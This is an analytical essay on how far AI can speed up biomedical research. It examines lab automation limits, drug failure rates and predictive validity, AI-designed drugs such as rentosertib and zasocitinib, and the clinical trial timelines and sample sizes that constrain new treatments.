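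Routine work is still difficult. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science*, also from November, introduced a test of 100 ordinary laboratory tasks, because real experiments produce failures, ambiguous images and conflicting observations that published figures leave out. Scientific American's *The lab never sleeps. Can the science keep up?* reported that when a robot fails at night in a Berkeley materials laboratory that runs around the clock, an alert goes to a sleeping graduate student, who can check the cameras and try to fix the fault from bed.

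None of these results is a discovery on the scale of CRISPR, the kind Amodei's thesis is about. But the systems also fall well short of the AI he describes, so their record so far doesn't refute him. They have mostly made it faster to produce leads and candidate molecules, each of which then needs testing. Laboratories will therefore have more testing to do unless the leads are also much better than the ones scientists would have found themselves.

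### How much faster a research project could go

Researchers in Vienna have tried to put numbers on the speed-up. Hebenstreit, Convalexius and colleagues (2026), in *What are the limits to biomedical research acceleration through general-purpose AI?*, divide a project into work that AI can speed up and biological waiting that it can't:

total research time = (compressible time ÷ acceleration factor) + non-compressible time

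Their example is a three-year project, roughly the length of a PhD. It has 24 months of thinking (including reading, planning, analysis and writing) and 12 months of laboratory work. Three of the laboratory months are spent waiting for processes that nobody can speed up, such as cell growth.

| Thinking | Laboratory work | Project length (months) | Overall speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | Unchanged | 36 | 1× |
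| 2× faster | 2× faster | 19.5 | 1.8× |
| 100× faster | Unchanged | 12.2 | 3× |
| 100× faster | 2× faster | 7.7 | 4.7× |
| 100× faster | 25× faster | 3.6 | 10× |

*The laboratory speed-ups do not apply to the three months of waiting.*

If AI thinks 100 times as fast as people but the laboratory stays the same, the 36-month project goes only three times as fast. If the laboratory also works 25 times as fast, the project goes ten times as fast and takes 3.6 months, three of which are spent waiting. Even infinitely fast thinking and robots would make the project only twelve times as fast, because the three months of waiting would remain.

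The result depends heavily on the assumption that three months of the laboratory work are spent waiting. If six months were spent waiting, the fastest version of the project would take about 6.5 months, a speed-up of 5.6 times. If all 12 were, as might happen in a long animal study, the speed-up would be three times and better robots would not help. Tenfold acceleration therefore looks possible for research on molecules and cells, given enough automated laboratories, but three to six times is more realistic for much of the research on whole animals and slow diseases.

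The factors of 100 and 25 are also optimistic. Hebenstreit and colleagues based them on 20 measurements from 16 publications, many of which timed a single task in favourable conditions. In one case, an AI took eight minutes to write Wikipedia-style articles that take human editors 10 to 40 hours, but writing an encyclopedia article is very different from planning a good experiment. For current AI, the researchers assume a factor of two for both kinds of work.

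The Vienna researchers also surveyed eight senior biomedical researchers, whose own projects had taken six years on average. Seven of the eight thought the highest speed-up factors were too high for carrying out experiments, and seven thought so for generating hypotheses. All seven who answered the question about designing experiments agreed. The respondents found large gains more plausible for ethics approval and for writing and publishing papers. Eight people are too few to settle the matter, and experts can underestimate a technology they have not yet used. But there is evidence for their view of publishing. One study cited in the Vienna paper found that peer review took 17 weeks, although reviewers spend only about six hours on a paper in each round. AI could remove much of that delay even if its knowledge of biology did not improve.

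The formula applies to one project at a time, so it leaves out two possibilities that matter to Amodei. AI could choose better projects, and it could run many more of them at once. If there were three times as many laboratories and each finished projects in a tenth of the time, they would complete 30 times as many projects a year. But a series of discoveries that each depend on the previous one would go only ten times as fast. And if laboratories are full and can't work faster, quicker thinking will mostly increase the number of projects waiting for laboratory time.

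### Mathematics gets its answers sooner

AI has solved famous open problems in mathematics, where it can do nearly all the work by thinking and computing. A computer can check a formal proof, and a failed attempt wastes only computing time, so a system can try thousands of approaches overnight. Parts of theoretical physics work the same way. OpenAI's *Science* page lists a November 2026 project in which GPT-6 Astra helped turn an idea for defining the Standard Model, the main theory of particle physics, into a detailed proof.

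Smith and colleagues point out that AI reasoning models had worked mostly on problems a computer could verify, and that ideas in biology are harder to judge because somebody has to test them in a laboratory. This slows training as well as research. Developers can train a model on millions of mathematics problems and check its answers immediately, but an experiment on cells may take days and may give a wrong result because of a contaminated dish. The Ginkgo team thinks its robots now produce enough data to train models directly on laboratory results. That would help most with experiments that are quick and cheap to repeat.

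Javorsky goes further, arguing that mathematics and physics have known rules, while biology has no first principles for an AI to reason from. She adds that covering the earth in computer chips would not provide enough computing power to simulate one minute of a human body. That may well be true, but scientists developed vaccines and antibiotics without simulating a body. Her argument shows that AI will have to do experiments, which Amodei already assumes.

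Good judgment is more valuable when experiments are slow, because every bad choice wastes months. Suppose a team has a one-in-ten chance of success with each experiment, each experiment takes four months, and the team must run them one after another. It will need ten attempts on average, or 40 months. An AI that raised the chance to one in two would cut the average to two attempts, or eight months, making the team five times as fast without shortening any experiment. Perfect judgment would cut the time to four months, and only faster experiments could reduce it further.

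How close AI could get to perfect judgment depends on the problem. Existing data contains a lot of information about which proteins will stick together, but much less about why tumours spread. Where better judgment isn't enough, AI could still improve the experiments. McCarty suggests replacing *E. coli*, which divides every 20 minutes at best, with a salt-marsh bacterium that doubles every 9.4 minutes. He also estimates that a modest improvement to a common method could save millions of hours a year across the more than 500,000 life scientists in the United States. These gains would come early and help almost everyone in the field, but they would do little for researchers who have to wait for mice to age.

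## Why treatments that work in the laboratory fail in people

About nine in ten drugs that enter human trials never reach approval. Each had already done well enough in cells and animals for a company to spend millions of dollars on it. If AI produced such drugs ten times as fast, most would still fail in people unless AI also became better at predicting which ones would work.

### Where drugs fail

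The best recent figures by phase come from Citeline, which sells data on the drug industry. *Why Are Clinical Development Success Rates Falling?* (Chancellor, 2024) analysed 10,954 programmes from 2014 to 2023, counting each drug-disease pair as one programme.

| Stage | Share that succeed | Programmes left, out of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Phase 1 | 47.3% | 473 |
| Phase 2 | 28.0% | 132 |
| Phase 3 | 55.0% | 73 |
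| Regulator's review | 91.8% | 67 |

The overall success rate is therefore 6.7%, down from 10.4% in a 2014 analysis of the same database. Phase 2 has the lowest success rate because it is usually the first real test of whether a drug works against the disease. Phase 1 nevertheless eliminates more drugs. The share of drugs that passed it fell from more than 75% in 2006–08 to less than 40% in 2021–23, partly because companies now enrol patients in phase 1, look for early signs of benefit and drop weak drugs sooner. Success rates in the later phases also fell, even though dropping weak drugs sooner should have raised them.

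Drugs for the diseases that kill the most people are less likely than average to be approved. Chancellor puts the chance of approval at 6.0% for cardiovascular drugs, 5.3% for neurology drugs and 4.7% for cancer drugs, compared with 19.1% for drugs for blood disorders.

The success rate is somewhat higher if we count drugs instead of programmes, since a drug that fails in four diseases and works in a fifth counts as a success. Schuhmacher, Hinder and colleagues, in *Benchmarking R&D success rates of leading pharmaceutical companies*, found 274 approvals from 2,092 active ingredients at 18 large firms between 2006 and 2022, a success rate of 13%.

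Failure on this scale goes back decades. In *Need for NAMs*, Filipova, Boomgaarden and colleagues (2026) pooled 25 publications and found average failure rates of 90% in the 1960s, 80% in the 1980s and 91% in the 2010s. They attribute about 77% of failures to biology: the drug didn't work, wasn't safe, or didn't reach the right part of the body in the right amount. Several of them belong to groups that oppose animal testing or to firms that make alternatives, but their numbers come from other people's studies and fit Citeline's.

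The largest biological cause of failure is lack of effect, which accounted for a little over half of failures in phases 2 and 3 in the early 2010s. Safety problems accounted for about a quarter. At those rates, around 200 of every 1,000 programmes reach phase 2 or 3 and then fail because the drug doesn't help patients enough.

In a newer study, Epistemic AI (2026), a company that sells research software, examined 3,180 phase 2 and 3 trials that ended early between 2013 and 2023 and found that business decisions had overtaken lack of effect as the main reason for stopping. But the study leaves out trials that ran to their planned end and found no benefit, which include many of the clearest failures. Companies may also describe a decision to stop as strategic when early results were disappointing.

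### Why a slightly better test can beat many more tests

Animals and people absorb drugs differently and are poisoned by different doses. One analysis that Filipova and colleagues cite estimated that animal tests identify only 19% of serious side effects in people. Laboratory results are also often unreliable. According to *Rewiring Drug Research and Development through Human Data-Driven Discovery (HD3)*, other laboratories could not reproduce an estimated 75–90% of preclinical findings from high-profile journals.

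Larger and more careful experiments would fix much of the second problem but not the first. An experiment on mice can produce the same result every time, and that result may still not hold in people. Predictive validity is how well results in cells, animals or simulations forecast results in people. Scannell and Bosley (2016) measure it as a correlation in *When Quality Beats Quantity*. A laboratory test with a correlation of 1 ranks drugs exactly as they would rank in patients, and one with a correlation of 0 ranks them no better than chance.

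In their model, each candidate drug has one score in the laboratory and another in people, both following a bell curve. The company takes forward only candidates above some laboratory score, and a candidate is a success if its human score is also high enough:

chance of success = share that pass in both the laboratory and people ÷ share that pass in the laboratory

Suppose one candidate in 100 would work in people, and the company takes forward only the best-scoring one in every 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 that it tests. The model gives these chances that a chosen drug works:

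| Correlation with human results | Best 1 in 1,000 | Best 1 in 10,000 | Best 1 in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 8% | 12% | 15% |
| 0.4 | 14% | 21% | 28% |
| 0.5 | 23% | 34% | 46% |

With a correlation of 0.3 and 1,000 candidates per choice, testing ten times as many candidates raises the chance of success from 8% to 12%. Improving the correlation to 0.4 raises the chance to 14% with no extra tests, and testing 100 times as many candidates at the original correlation raises it only slightly higher. A company that starts with just 100 candidates per choice and a correlation of 0.4 would instead gain a little more from testing ten times as many (9% to 14%) than from improving the correlation to 0.5 (9% to 13%). But drug companies usually screen far more than 100 compounds, and Scannell and Bosley find that improving the test helps more across much of the range they examined.

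They also note that most researchers would consider a change of 0.1 small or be unable to detect it. A tenfold increase in the number of compounds a machine tests each day is obvious, but a slight fall in how well its results apply to patients may go unnoticed for years. A company can therefore buy faster equipment, lose a little validity and end up with fewer medicines.

AI now produces candidate treatments quickly, and these are most useful where laboratory tests already predict well what will work in people. Where the correlation between laboratory results and results in people is close to zero, a million extra candidates make almost no difference.

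### Eroom's law

The tools of drug research have improved greatly before. During the 1980s and 1990s, the number of drug-like molecules a chemist could make in a year rose about 800-fold. DNA sequencing has become more than a billion times faster since the 1970s. Yet between 1950 and 2010, the number of new drugs approved in the United States per billion dollars of research spending, adjusted for inflation, halved about every nine years. In 2012, Scannell and his colleagues named this trend Eroom's law. "Eroom" is "Moore" spelled backwards, a reference to Moore's law, the steady doubling of the number of transistors on a chip. *Integration of microphysiological systems with computational and digital twin modeling* estimates the total fall at about 80-fold, while Scannell and Bosley put it closer to 100-fold.

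*The Pharmaceutical Industry in 2025* reports that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved about 25 new drugs a year in 2000–2010, about 50 a year in 2018–2024 and 46 in 2025. So Javorsky's claim that approvals have stayed flat is true of recent years but not of the whole period since 2000. R&D spending has grown faster than approvals, and The Century of Biology's *AI Versus Eroom's Law*, a newsletter essay by a biotech investor, reports that Scannell's latest figures show the number of drugs approved per dollar is still falling.

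Scannell and Bosley suspect that much of this failure comes from a decline in predictive validity, which is how well laboratory results predict results in people. A good laboratory model of a disease tends to lead to good treatments, so researchers then have less reason to work on that disease. They move on to diseases that remain untreated partly because their models are poor. If this is right, the average validity of the models in use can fall even while every individual model improves.

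Eroom's law has other explanations too. New drugs must compete with a growing number of good older ones. Trials have also become much more expensive. George Yancopoulos, a co-founder of the large American biotech company Regeneron, recalled that they cost $10,000 per patient when the firm began in 1988 and said they can now cost $500,000. A US government report that the newsletter cites put laboratory and animal work at only 7% of what companies spend directly on a new drug. Costs might have risen even more without faster discovery tools, so Eroom's law can't show that those tools were useless. But enormous gains in speed didn't stop costs from rising, and AI's supporters need a reason to expect a different result this time.

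Some methods have improved the odds of success. Some people carry a natural variant of a gene that does roughly what a proposed drug would do, so their health gives an early sign of the drug's effects. Drugs with such genetic support are two to three times as likely to succeed, according to The Century of Biology. The drug company AstraZeneca, which judges each project against strict criteria, had a failure rate of 78% among 102 drugs it tested between 2012 and 2016. That was far below the average, though other companies' experience suggests it is hard to repeat.

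### How AI-designed drugs have fared

The most quoted figures come from the Boston Consulting Group. Its 2024 analysis, *How successful are AI-discovered drugs in clinical trials?*, found that 80–90% of AI-discovered drugs passed phase 1, well above the industry average, but only about 40% passed phase 2. According to ProMarket, the sample was about two dozen molecules.

The consultants call 40% normal for the industry, but BioSpace's *AI-Enabled Clinical Improvements Confirm Biotech Hype as Success Rates Rise* reports that the research firm PitchBook compares it with an average of 29%. PitchBook counted only ten completed trials at AI-focused companies. Four successes in ten trials would be consistent with a true success rate anywhere from about 12% to 74%.

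Newer evidence shows a similar pattern. *IQVIA Institute's Global R&D Trends 2026 Report Finds Credible Signal* (Roland, 2026) compared small companies that use AI with similar companies that don't. The AI group had a 75% success rate in phase 1, substantially higher than the other group's, but the two groups did equally well in phase 2. Too few AI drugs had been through phase 3 to compare.

If AI raised phase 1 success to 85% and the other rates in Citeline's figures stayed the same, the overall success rate would rise from 6.7% to 12%. That would be a valuable improvement, but 88% of drugs would still fail. If AI also raised phase 2 success from 28% to 40%, the overall rate would be 17%.

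AI may also contribute less to the phase 1 advantage than it seems to. Andreas Bender and colleagues note in *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Drug Discovery* that most AI programmes work on familiar biology and chemistry, where safety problems are less likely. Passing phase 1 also depends partly on a company's decision to continue, and a small firm with only one or two drugs may be more willing to continue than a large one with fifty.

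#### Rentosertib

Insilico Medicine's drug rentosertib is the strongest test so far of whether AI can find new biology. It is a pill for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that progressively scars the lungs and usually kills within a few years of diagnosis. Springer Nature Communities' *AI Meets IPF* explains that AI identified both the molecule and its target, a protein called TNIK.

In the phase 2a trial, 71 patients in China took a placebo or one of several doses of rentosertib for 12 weeks. Insilico Medicine (2026) reports that patients on the highest dose could breathe out 98.4 mL more air on average. *AI-Designed Rentosertib Improves Lung Function in Phase IIa IPF Trial* (Particle News) reports that the placebo group lost 20.3 mL and that several patients suffered liver injury. A difference of almost 120 mL is encouraging in a disease that normally only gets worse, but each group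 was small and 12 weeks is short. The trial could not show whether patients live longer.

Insilico then went straight to phase 3 in China, skipping the larger phase 2b trial that would normally come next. Clinical Research News' *Insilico Medicine Launches Phase III Trial for AI-Developed Drug* (2026) describes a conventional design in which 320 patients over 40 are randomly assigned to take the drug or a placebo for 52 weeks, and neither they nor their doctors know which they are taking. According to AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker*, the first patient received a dose in September 2026, and the main results are expected in October 2029. Insilico's chief executive, Alex Zhavoronkov, said the company can get from nothing to a drug candidate in 9 to 18 months, but after that "you're moving with the speed of traffic."

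#### Zasocitinib and the dispute over the label

The drug closest to approval is zasocitinib, a psoriasis pill the Japanese company Takeda acquired from Nimbus Therapeutics. Nearly 3,000 people took part in the phase 3 research behind its application, according to HCPLive's *Are Oral Treatments Changing Psoriasis Care?* (2026). AJMC (2026) reports that 52–61% of patients improved by at least 90% on a standard measure of severity. *Takeda's $4B TYK2 drug tops Bristol Myers' Sotyktu in head-to-head test* (Gardner, 2026) reports that zasocitinib also beat Sotyktu, an approved drug with the same target. The FDA should decide in mid-March 2027, according to pharmaphorum's *FDA to decide on Takeda's psoriasis blockbuster hope in Q1* (2026).

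If the FDA approves zasocitinib, many people will call it the first AI-designed medicine, but Nimbus's head of research has objected to similar wording. According to AIAIAI.FYI, Nimbus used machine learning and physics-based simulations together to assess more than 13,000 compounds, and identified the drug in 2020. Drug chemists used such simulations long before the current AI boom.

The label matters because AI can do different jobs. In the programmes Roland examined, companies mostly used AI to design a molecule against a target that biologists already knew. Fewer used it to find the target, and only a handful did both. A better molecule may be safer and easier to take, which helps in phase 1. But if the target has little to do with the disease, even a perfect molecule will fail in phase 2. Zasocitinib is a drug for psoriasis, which kills very few people. An approved drug already acted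 on the same target, so zasocitinib's success is little evidence that AI can find the causes of diseases that doctors can't yet treat.

Some AI drugs have failed early. The biotech company Verge Genomics used AI to identify a drug for ALS, a fatal disease of the nerves that control movement, but the drug never got beyond an early trial (Bilodeau, 2026, *How well are AI-discovered drugs faring in the clinic?*). Schrödinger, whose software simulates molecules, halted its leukaemia drug SGR-2921 in August 2025 after it contributed to two deaths, according to IntuitionLabs. Most drugs fail, so individual failures prove little about AI drug design, but they do show that human testing is not a formality for drugs designed by computer.

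### Virtual cells, organoids and human data

A virtual cell is a computer model that predicts how a real cell would respond to a drug or a genetic change. It could save much laboratory work, but a model trained only on cell experiments has the same limits as those experiments. If their results have a correlation of 0.4 with results in patients, a perfect simulation of them will also have a correlation of 0.4. A company could use the model to run 100 times as many tests, but each test would predict results in patients no better than before. Better predictions would require training the model on data from something closer to a patient.

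Organoids are small clumps of human tissue that researchers grow to imitate an organ. Organs-on-chips keep human cells in tiny channels with fluid flowing past. Both avoid the differences between mice and people, and an American law, the FDA Modernization Act 2.0, lets companies use such methods in place of some animal tests. They seem most promising for detecting damage to a particular organ, such as the liver. Brain tissue in a dish is a much poorer model of a whole patient, such as a 75-year-old with dementia, failing kidneys and 40 years of high blood pressure.

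These methods can be useful even if they are no better than animal tests, as long as their errors are different. Scannell and Bosley show that two tests are more useful together when their results are weakly correlated. A second test that mostly repeats the errors of the first can even reduce the chance of choosing a good drug.

The most direct way to raise predictive validity is to learn from people. Mahajan, who works for the cancer AI startup Noetik, argues in *AI After Drug Development* that medicine has plenty of drug candidates and that human data is the hardest kind to get. Noetik uses AI models to analyse tumours and predict which patients will respond to a drug. He would count it a success if such methods cut the failure rate of cancer drugs from 95% to 70%, which would mean that six times as many drugs succeed out of the same number tested. He concedes that the approach has not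 clearly worked yet and that nobody can yet simulate a human being.

Some of the necessary data already exists. Artera AI used tissue samples from other companies' old phase 3 trials to build an FDA-approved test that predicts which men with prostate cancer will benefit from a hormone treatment. But companies often threw their samples away or measured only one or two things in them, and those that kept samples are reluctant to share them. Persuading these companies to share might improve predictive validity more than another advance in AI would, and it would cost less than running new trials.

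Researchers can also check a new laboratory test against old drugs whose effects in people they already know. To show that the new test's results have a correlation of 0.5 with results in people, compared with 0.4 for an old test, they would need human results for roughly 250 drugs, even if they knew the old test's correlation exactly. The 18 large companies that Schuhmacher and colleagues studied tested 2,092 drugs in 17 years across all diseases, so few individual diseases have had that many. Where almost every drug has failed, researchers also have hardly any successes to learn from.

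AI could therefore make some good predictions without many more human trials, because it could learn a lot from existing evidence about side effects and about diseases with a long record of both successful and failed drugs. Given what genetics and AstraZeneca's selection process have already achieved, an overall success rate of 15–20% looks realistic without a scientific revolution. A rate of 50% or more would probably require much more data on how sick people respond to new drugs, most of which would come from new trials.

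Another option is to accept poor predictions and test many more drugs in people at once. If 30 drugs each had a 6.7% chance of success and their chances were independent, there would be an 87% chance that at least one would work. But the chances are rarely independent, because companies tend to pursue the same few theories of a disease, and 30 drugs based on the same mistaken theory will all fail. An AI that proposed 30 different theories would considerably improve the chance that at least one drug worked, even if it couldn't tell which theory was right. The 30 trials would still need enough patients, and in a slow disease such as Alzheimer's the results might take years.

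## Clinical trials and regulatory approval

Even a drug that works has to go through years of trials before doctors can prescribe it. According to *Valuation of Medical Innovation in Orphan Diseases*, a paper on the economics of rare-disease drugs, the path from phase 1 to approval took about 10.5 years on average between 2011 and 2020. If an AI produced an effective cancer drug tomorrow and the trials went at that pace, the drug would be approved in 2037.

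### Where the ten years go

Phase 1 takes 2.3 of those years, phase 2 takes 3.6, phase 3 takes 3.3 and the regulator's review takes 1.3. Other estimates are shorter, partly because they cover different drugs or use different start and end points. The same paper cites a median of 8.3 years for innovative drugs. *Clinical development and marketing application review times for novel orphan-designated drugs* found that rare-disease drugs approved in the US from 2020 to 2023 took a median of 7.2 years to get from the first trial to the application for approval.

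Each patient takes the drug for only part of a clinical trial. The phase 3 trial of rentosertib, the AI-designed lung drug, will treat each of its 320 patients for 52 weeks, but its main results are expected 37 months after the first dose. Finding patients probably accounts for most of the other 25 months, because the last person to join starts treatment long after the first.

Much of the delay comes before anyone takes the drug. An American company usually asks for a meeting with the FDA and later files an investigational new drug application (IND), which describes the drug, the safety evidence and the planned trial. *Operation TrialBlazer* (2026), a reform plan from the US Department of Health and Human Services, puts the average time between the meeting request and the application at 380 days. The FDA then has 30 days to object. After that, ethics reviews and contracts with hospitals can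 add up to 13 months before the first patient enrols. Companies spend some of the 380 days testing the drug's safety in animals and manufacturing it, but the 13 months are almost all paperwork and negotiation.

Recruitment is slow even when patients are willing. HHS cites a study in which more than 70% of cancer patients were willing to join a trial but fewer than 5% received treatment in one. Doctors have little time to refer patients, many hospitals run no trials, and strict entry rules exclude many people who volunteer. An AI with access to medical records could find eligible patients in minutes, but they would still need a participating hospital nearby. For rare diseases, there may be too few patients to recruit quickly by any method.

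Treatment and follow-up are the parts of a trial whose length depends on biology. A phase 1 volunteer may take a drug for only a few days, but researchers raise the dose in steps and wait to see whether side effects appear before they treat the next group. In phase 3, they have to wait for the disease to get better or worse.

After each trial, the company checks and analyses the data, decides whether to continue, raises money and plans the next trial. Some companies already avoid this gap between phases. *Research and development investments for biologics independently developed by US biotechnology startups* looked at nine biologics, which are drugs made in living cells. Eight had either no phase 1 trial or one that ran together with phase 2. The median time from first trial to approval for all nine was still 7.9 years.

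| Part | Typical length | What sets the pace |
|---|---|---|
| Preparing the first application | About a year | Mostly administrative |
| Setting up a trial | 3 to 13 months | Administrative |
| Recruitment | Weeks in phase 1, often 1 to 2 years in phase 3 | Mostly administrative, except in rare diseases |
| Treatment and follow-up | Days to months in phase 1, months in phase 2, 1 to 5 years in phase 3 | Biological |
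| Analysis | 2 to 6 months | Administrative |
| Gaps between phases | None to a year or more | Administrative and financial |
| Regulatory review | 6 to 16 months | Administrative |

*The lengths for recruitment, analysis and gaps are rough estimates. Preparation comes before the 10.5 years begin.*

The FDA's review is a smaller obstacle than its reputation suggests. Abolishing it would save only about an eighth of the 10.5 years. *Changing R&D models in research-based pharmaceutical companies* reports that reviews became much faster after a law made companies help pay for them. Trials later became longer. Drugs approved in 2005–2009 had spent an average of 6.4 years in trials, while the median for projects under way in 2008–2012 was 9.1 years.

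Shortening the time around the trials could save far more time. Rentosertib's phase 2a and phase 3 trials treat patients for a total of 64 weeks. With instant paperwork, fast recruitment and no gaps between trials, a drug like that might get through all three phases in about two years. A drug whose patients need five years of follow-up would still take at least five years, even with perfect administration.

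### Do trials take long because drugs barely work?

Amodei thinks much of the delay occurs because drugs don't work very well. The average cancer drug extends life by a few months and has serious side effects, so researchers need a huge trial to tell whether it does more good than harm. In *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei argues that a drug with a large, obvious benefit would get through the whole process much faster, in about a year. In a 2026 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he said that trials would speed up greatly but "not infinitely".

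In *AI Won't Automatically Accelerate Clinical Trials*, Ruxandra Teslo says Amodei confuses a drug's chance of success with the speed of its trial. Teslo is a geneticist by training who co-founded a project to make trials cheaper and faster. Hospitals don't sign contracts sooner for a promising drug, she says, and it still takes time for patients to absorb the drug and for side effects to appear. She attributes the one-year figure to Amodei's remarks in the interview. Patel supposed that figure there, but Amodei had already given roughly the same one in his essay, so her criticism still applies to him.

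Teslo's best example is osteoporosis, which weakens bones, mostly in women after menopause. Rats lose bone in much the same way after researchers remove their ovaries, and a drug that helps the rats usually helps people. About 84% of osteoporosis drugs that enter phase 3 succeed, compared with an average of 58% for all diseases. Yet the trials typically need 10,000 to 16,000 people, last three to five years and cost between $500 million and $1 billion, because fractures are uncommon even among people with weak bones and researchers need enough of them to compare the groups. Only two osteoporosis drugs remain in late-stage trials. Teslo blames the cost of proving that new drugs work, since the biology is well understood.

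A standard formula helps to settle the dispute. In a trial that gives half the patients the drug and compares how many die in each group, the number of deaths researchers need to record is:

deaths needed = 4(1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ (ln HR)²

HR is the death rate with the drug divided by the death rate without it, and ln is the natural logarithm. The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5% if the drug makes no difference. The 0.84 gives the trial an 80% chance of detecting an effect of the stated size. A drug that cuts the death rate by 20% has an HR of 0.8, so its trial needs about 630 deaths. The trial of a drug that cuts the death rate by 80% needs only about 12.

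Suppose 10,000 patients join on the same day, half of them get the drug, and 2% of untreated patients die each year. The untreated half will have about 100 deaths a year. If the drug cuts deaths by 20%, the treated half will have about 80, and the trial will reach 630 deaths in about three and a half years. If it cuts them by 80%, the treated half will have about 20, and the trial will reach 12 deaths in about five weeks.

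| Cut in the death rate | Deaths needed | Time with 10,000 patients |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2,825 | 17 years |
| 20% | 630 | 3.5 years |
| 50% | 65 | 5 months |
| 80% | 12 | 5 weeks |

If a drug has a strong effect, a company could also run a smaller trial. To get an answer within a year of treatment, it would need about 35,000 patients for the 20% drug but only 1,000 for the 80% drug. Because recruiting patients takes so long, a smaller trial might save more time than a shorter follow-up would.

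Amodei is therefore right that very effective drugs need much less testing to show a benefit. But a high chance of success doesn't shorten a trial, as Teslo correctly argues, because the formula doesn't include it. A trial of a drug that is certain to cut deaths by 20% must record as many deaths as a trial of a doubtful drug with the same effect. Osteoporosis drugs reliably reduce fractures, but only moderately. If 1% of untreated patients broke a hip each year, a trial with 12,000 people would take almost two and a half years to detect a 30% reduction. An 80% reduction would show in two months, if a drug could strengthen bone that quickly. But no bone drug will stop people from falling, which limits how large the effect can be.

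AI could help companies better predict which drugs will work without making the drugs' effects much larger. Companies would then avoid many failed trials, but each successful trial might take as long as before.

*An appraisal of drug development timelines in the Era of precision oncology* compared cancer drugs that doctors match to particular patients, usually by a feature of the tumour, with cancer drugs they give more generally. The matched drugs spent a median of 59 months in clinical development, compared with 94 months for the others. Matching should produce larger effects, so this fits Amodei's account. But the matched drugs still took nearly five years, and review took about six months for both groups. *Timelines of translational science* similarly found that drugs built on mature technology averaged 8.5 years in trials, compared with 11.5 years for the rest. Companies may have put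 more money behind their most promising drugs, which would make the effect of better science look larger than it was.

Teslo also argues that early trials produce new knowledge, in addition to testing whether a drug works. Dattani and Trefethen describe an example in *Hard Drugs*, a podcast on medical innovation. In the 1990s, scientists tested a drug called xanomeline against Alzheimer's disease. It barely slowed the patients' mental decline, but they had fewer hallucinations. It also caused vomiting and stomach pain, so its developers stopped working on it. Researchers later combined it with a second drug that blocks its effects outside the brain, and regulators approved the pair for schizophrenia in 2024. AI models also need results from human trials like these, since most of their training data comes from cells and animals. If Teslo is right, AI can't make trials a formality until many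 more people have taken part in early ones.

### What the formula leaves out

The five-week trial assumes that the drug starts working immediately. If it did nothing for six months and then cut deaths by 80%, about 100 people would die in the first six months, split evenly between the two groups. Those deaths would make the later difference harder to see, and the trial would need almost a year.

The formula also doesn't account for rare harms. If a drug kills one in 10,000 people who take it, there is a 61% chance that it will kill no one in a trial where 5,000 people take it. Researchers would need to give it to about 30,000 people to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one death. A trial of 1,000 people can be enough to show that a strong drug works, so it could go on sale with less safety evidence than a weak drug that needed a trial of 35,000.

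A defence of Amodei's scenario on the Asimov Press website argues that a miracle drug for a chronic disease would probably not need 15 years of studies if every patient was perfectly healthy a few months later. This is persuasive about the drug's benefit, but a few months of study can't reveal a cancer that the drug will cause in ten years. A sick patient may accept that risk more readily than a healthy one.

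Drugs that prevent disease in healthy people are the hardest to test, because few trial participants would become ill even without the drug. A trial of 10,000 people aged 40, each with a 0.2% chance of dying per year, would need about a year to detect an 80% cut in deaths and about 35 years to detect a 20% cut. Most preventive drugs would also take years to start saving lives, and drugs against aging could take decades.

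A drug can also work perfectly against one disease and have only a modest effect on deaths overall. A pill that prevented every cancer would cut total deaths by about 17%, and a trial would need to record around 900 deaths to detect that. Researchers could get an answer much sooner by counting only cancer deaths, but they might not notice if a pill that prevented 50 cancer deaths also caused 50 fatal heart attacks.

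### How covid vaccines went faster

Moderna gave its covid vaccine to its first trial volunteer on 16 March 2020, and the FDA authorised it nine months later, on 18 December. Amodei uses the covid vaccines as evidence that very effective treatments can get through trials and approval quickly, and thinks two months would arguably have been enough. The December decision was an emergency authorisation, which requires less evidence than a normal approval. The FDA did not fully approve a covid vaccine until August 2021.

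Companies saved much of the time by overlapping steps that they normally do in order. Pfizer and BioNTech merged phases 2 and 3 of their vaccine trial and began this large stage in July 2020, about three months after the first volunteers got their doses. Manufacturers made millions of doses before they knew whether the vaccines worked, and governments carried much of the financial risk. Regulators examined data as it arrived instead of waiting for a complete application.

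Developers and regulators shortened some steps in testing the Covid-19 vaccines. Pfizer and BioNTech recruited more than 43,000 people in under four months. The FDA accepted a median of two months of follow-up after the last dose for an emergency authorisation, though the trials went on collecting data afterwards.

The central experiment did not change. Researchers randomly assigned volunteers to the vaccine or a placebo, gave two doses, three weeks apart in the Pfizer trial, and waited for people to catch covid. By the formula above, a trial of a vaccine that prevents 95% of infections needs only about four infections to show that the vaccine has some effect. Pfizer planned for 164, because nobody knew in advance how well the vaccine would work and the FDA wanted proof of a substantial benefit. There were 170, of which 162 were in the placebo group. Researchers testing AI-designed drugs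 will also have to choose a trial's size before they know how well the drug works. They can check the results partway through and stop early, but set-up and recruitment may already have taken a year by then.

Authorising the vaccines after two months would have meant relying on antibody levels in small groups of volunteers, or deliberately infecting vaccinated people to see whether they fell ill. Either might have saved many lives in 2020. But even the full-sized trials were too small to find every problem. After the Oxford-AstraZeneca vaccine went into wide use, doctors discovered that it caused a dangerous clotting disorder in roughly one person in 100,000.

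Most drugs could not get through trials and approval as fast as the covid vaccines did. The virus was infecting large numbers of people, so researchers could tell within months whether the vaccines worked, and almost any adult could volunteer. Scientists had also spent years working on mRNA and on related coronaviruses. Hospitals and regulators put covid ahead of other work, which they couldn't do for a thousand AI-designed drugs at once.

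### Surrogate endpoints

An endpoint is an outcome that a clinical trial measures. A direct endpoint, such as death, a stroke or a broken hip, matters to patients in itself. A surrogate endpoint, such as blood pressure or tumour size, is one that researchers expect to predict a direct endpoint. Surrogates usually change much sooner, so trials that use them can be shorter and smaller.

Some surrogates have been very successful. The amount of HIV in a patient's blood predicts illness so well that companies can test new HIV drugs in months, without waiting for people to develop AIDS. The FDA's accelerated approval programme lets companies sell a drug for a serious disease based on promising surrogate results while they carry out further trials. According to *Valuation of Medical Innovation in Orphan Diseases*, drugs in the programme tend to finish development about three years sooner. Surrogates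 are also common in regular approvals. *Researchers concerned by underutilization of accelerated approval in oncology*, a report from RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists, describes a study of two decades of US cancer approvals for adults, most of which were regular approvals that extended a drug to new uses on the basis of surrogates.

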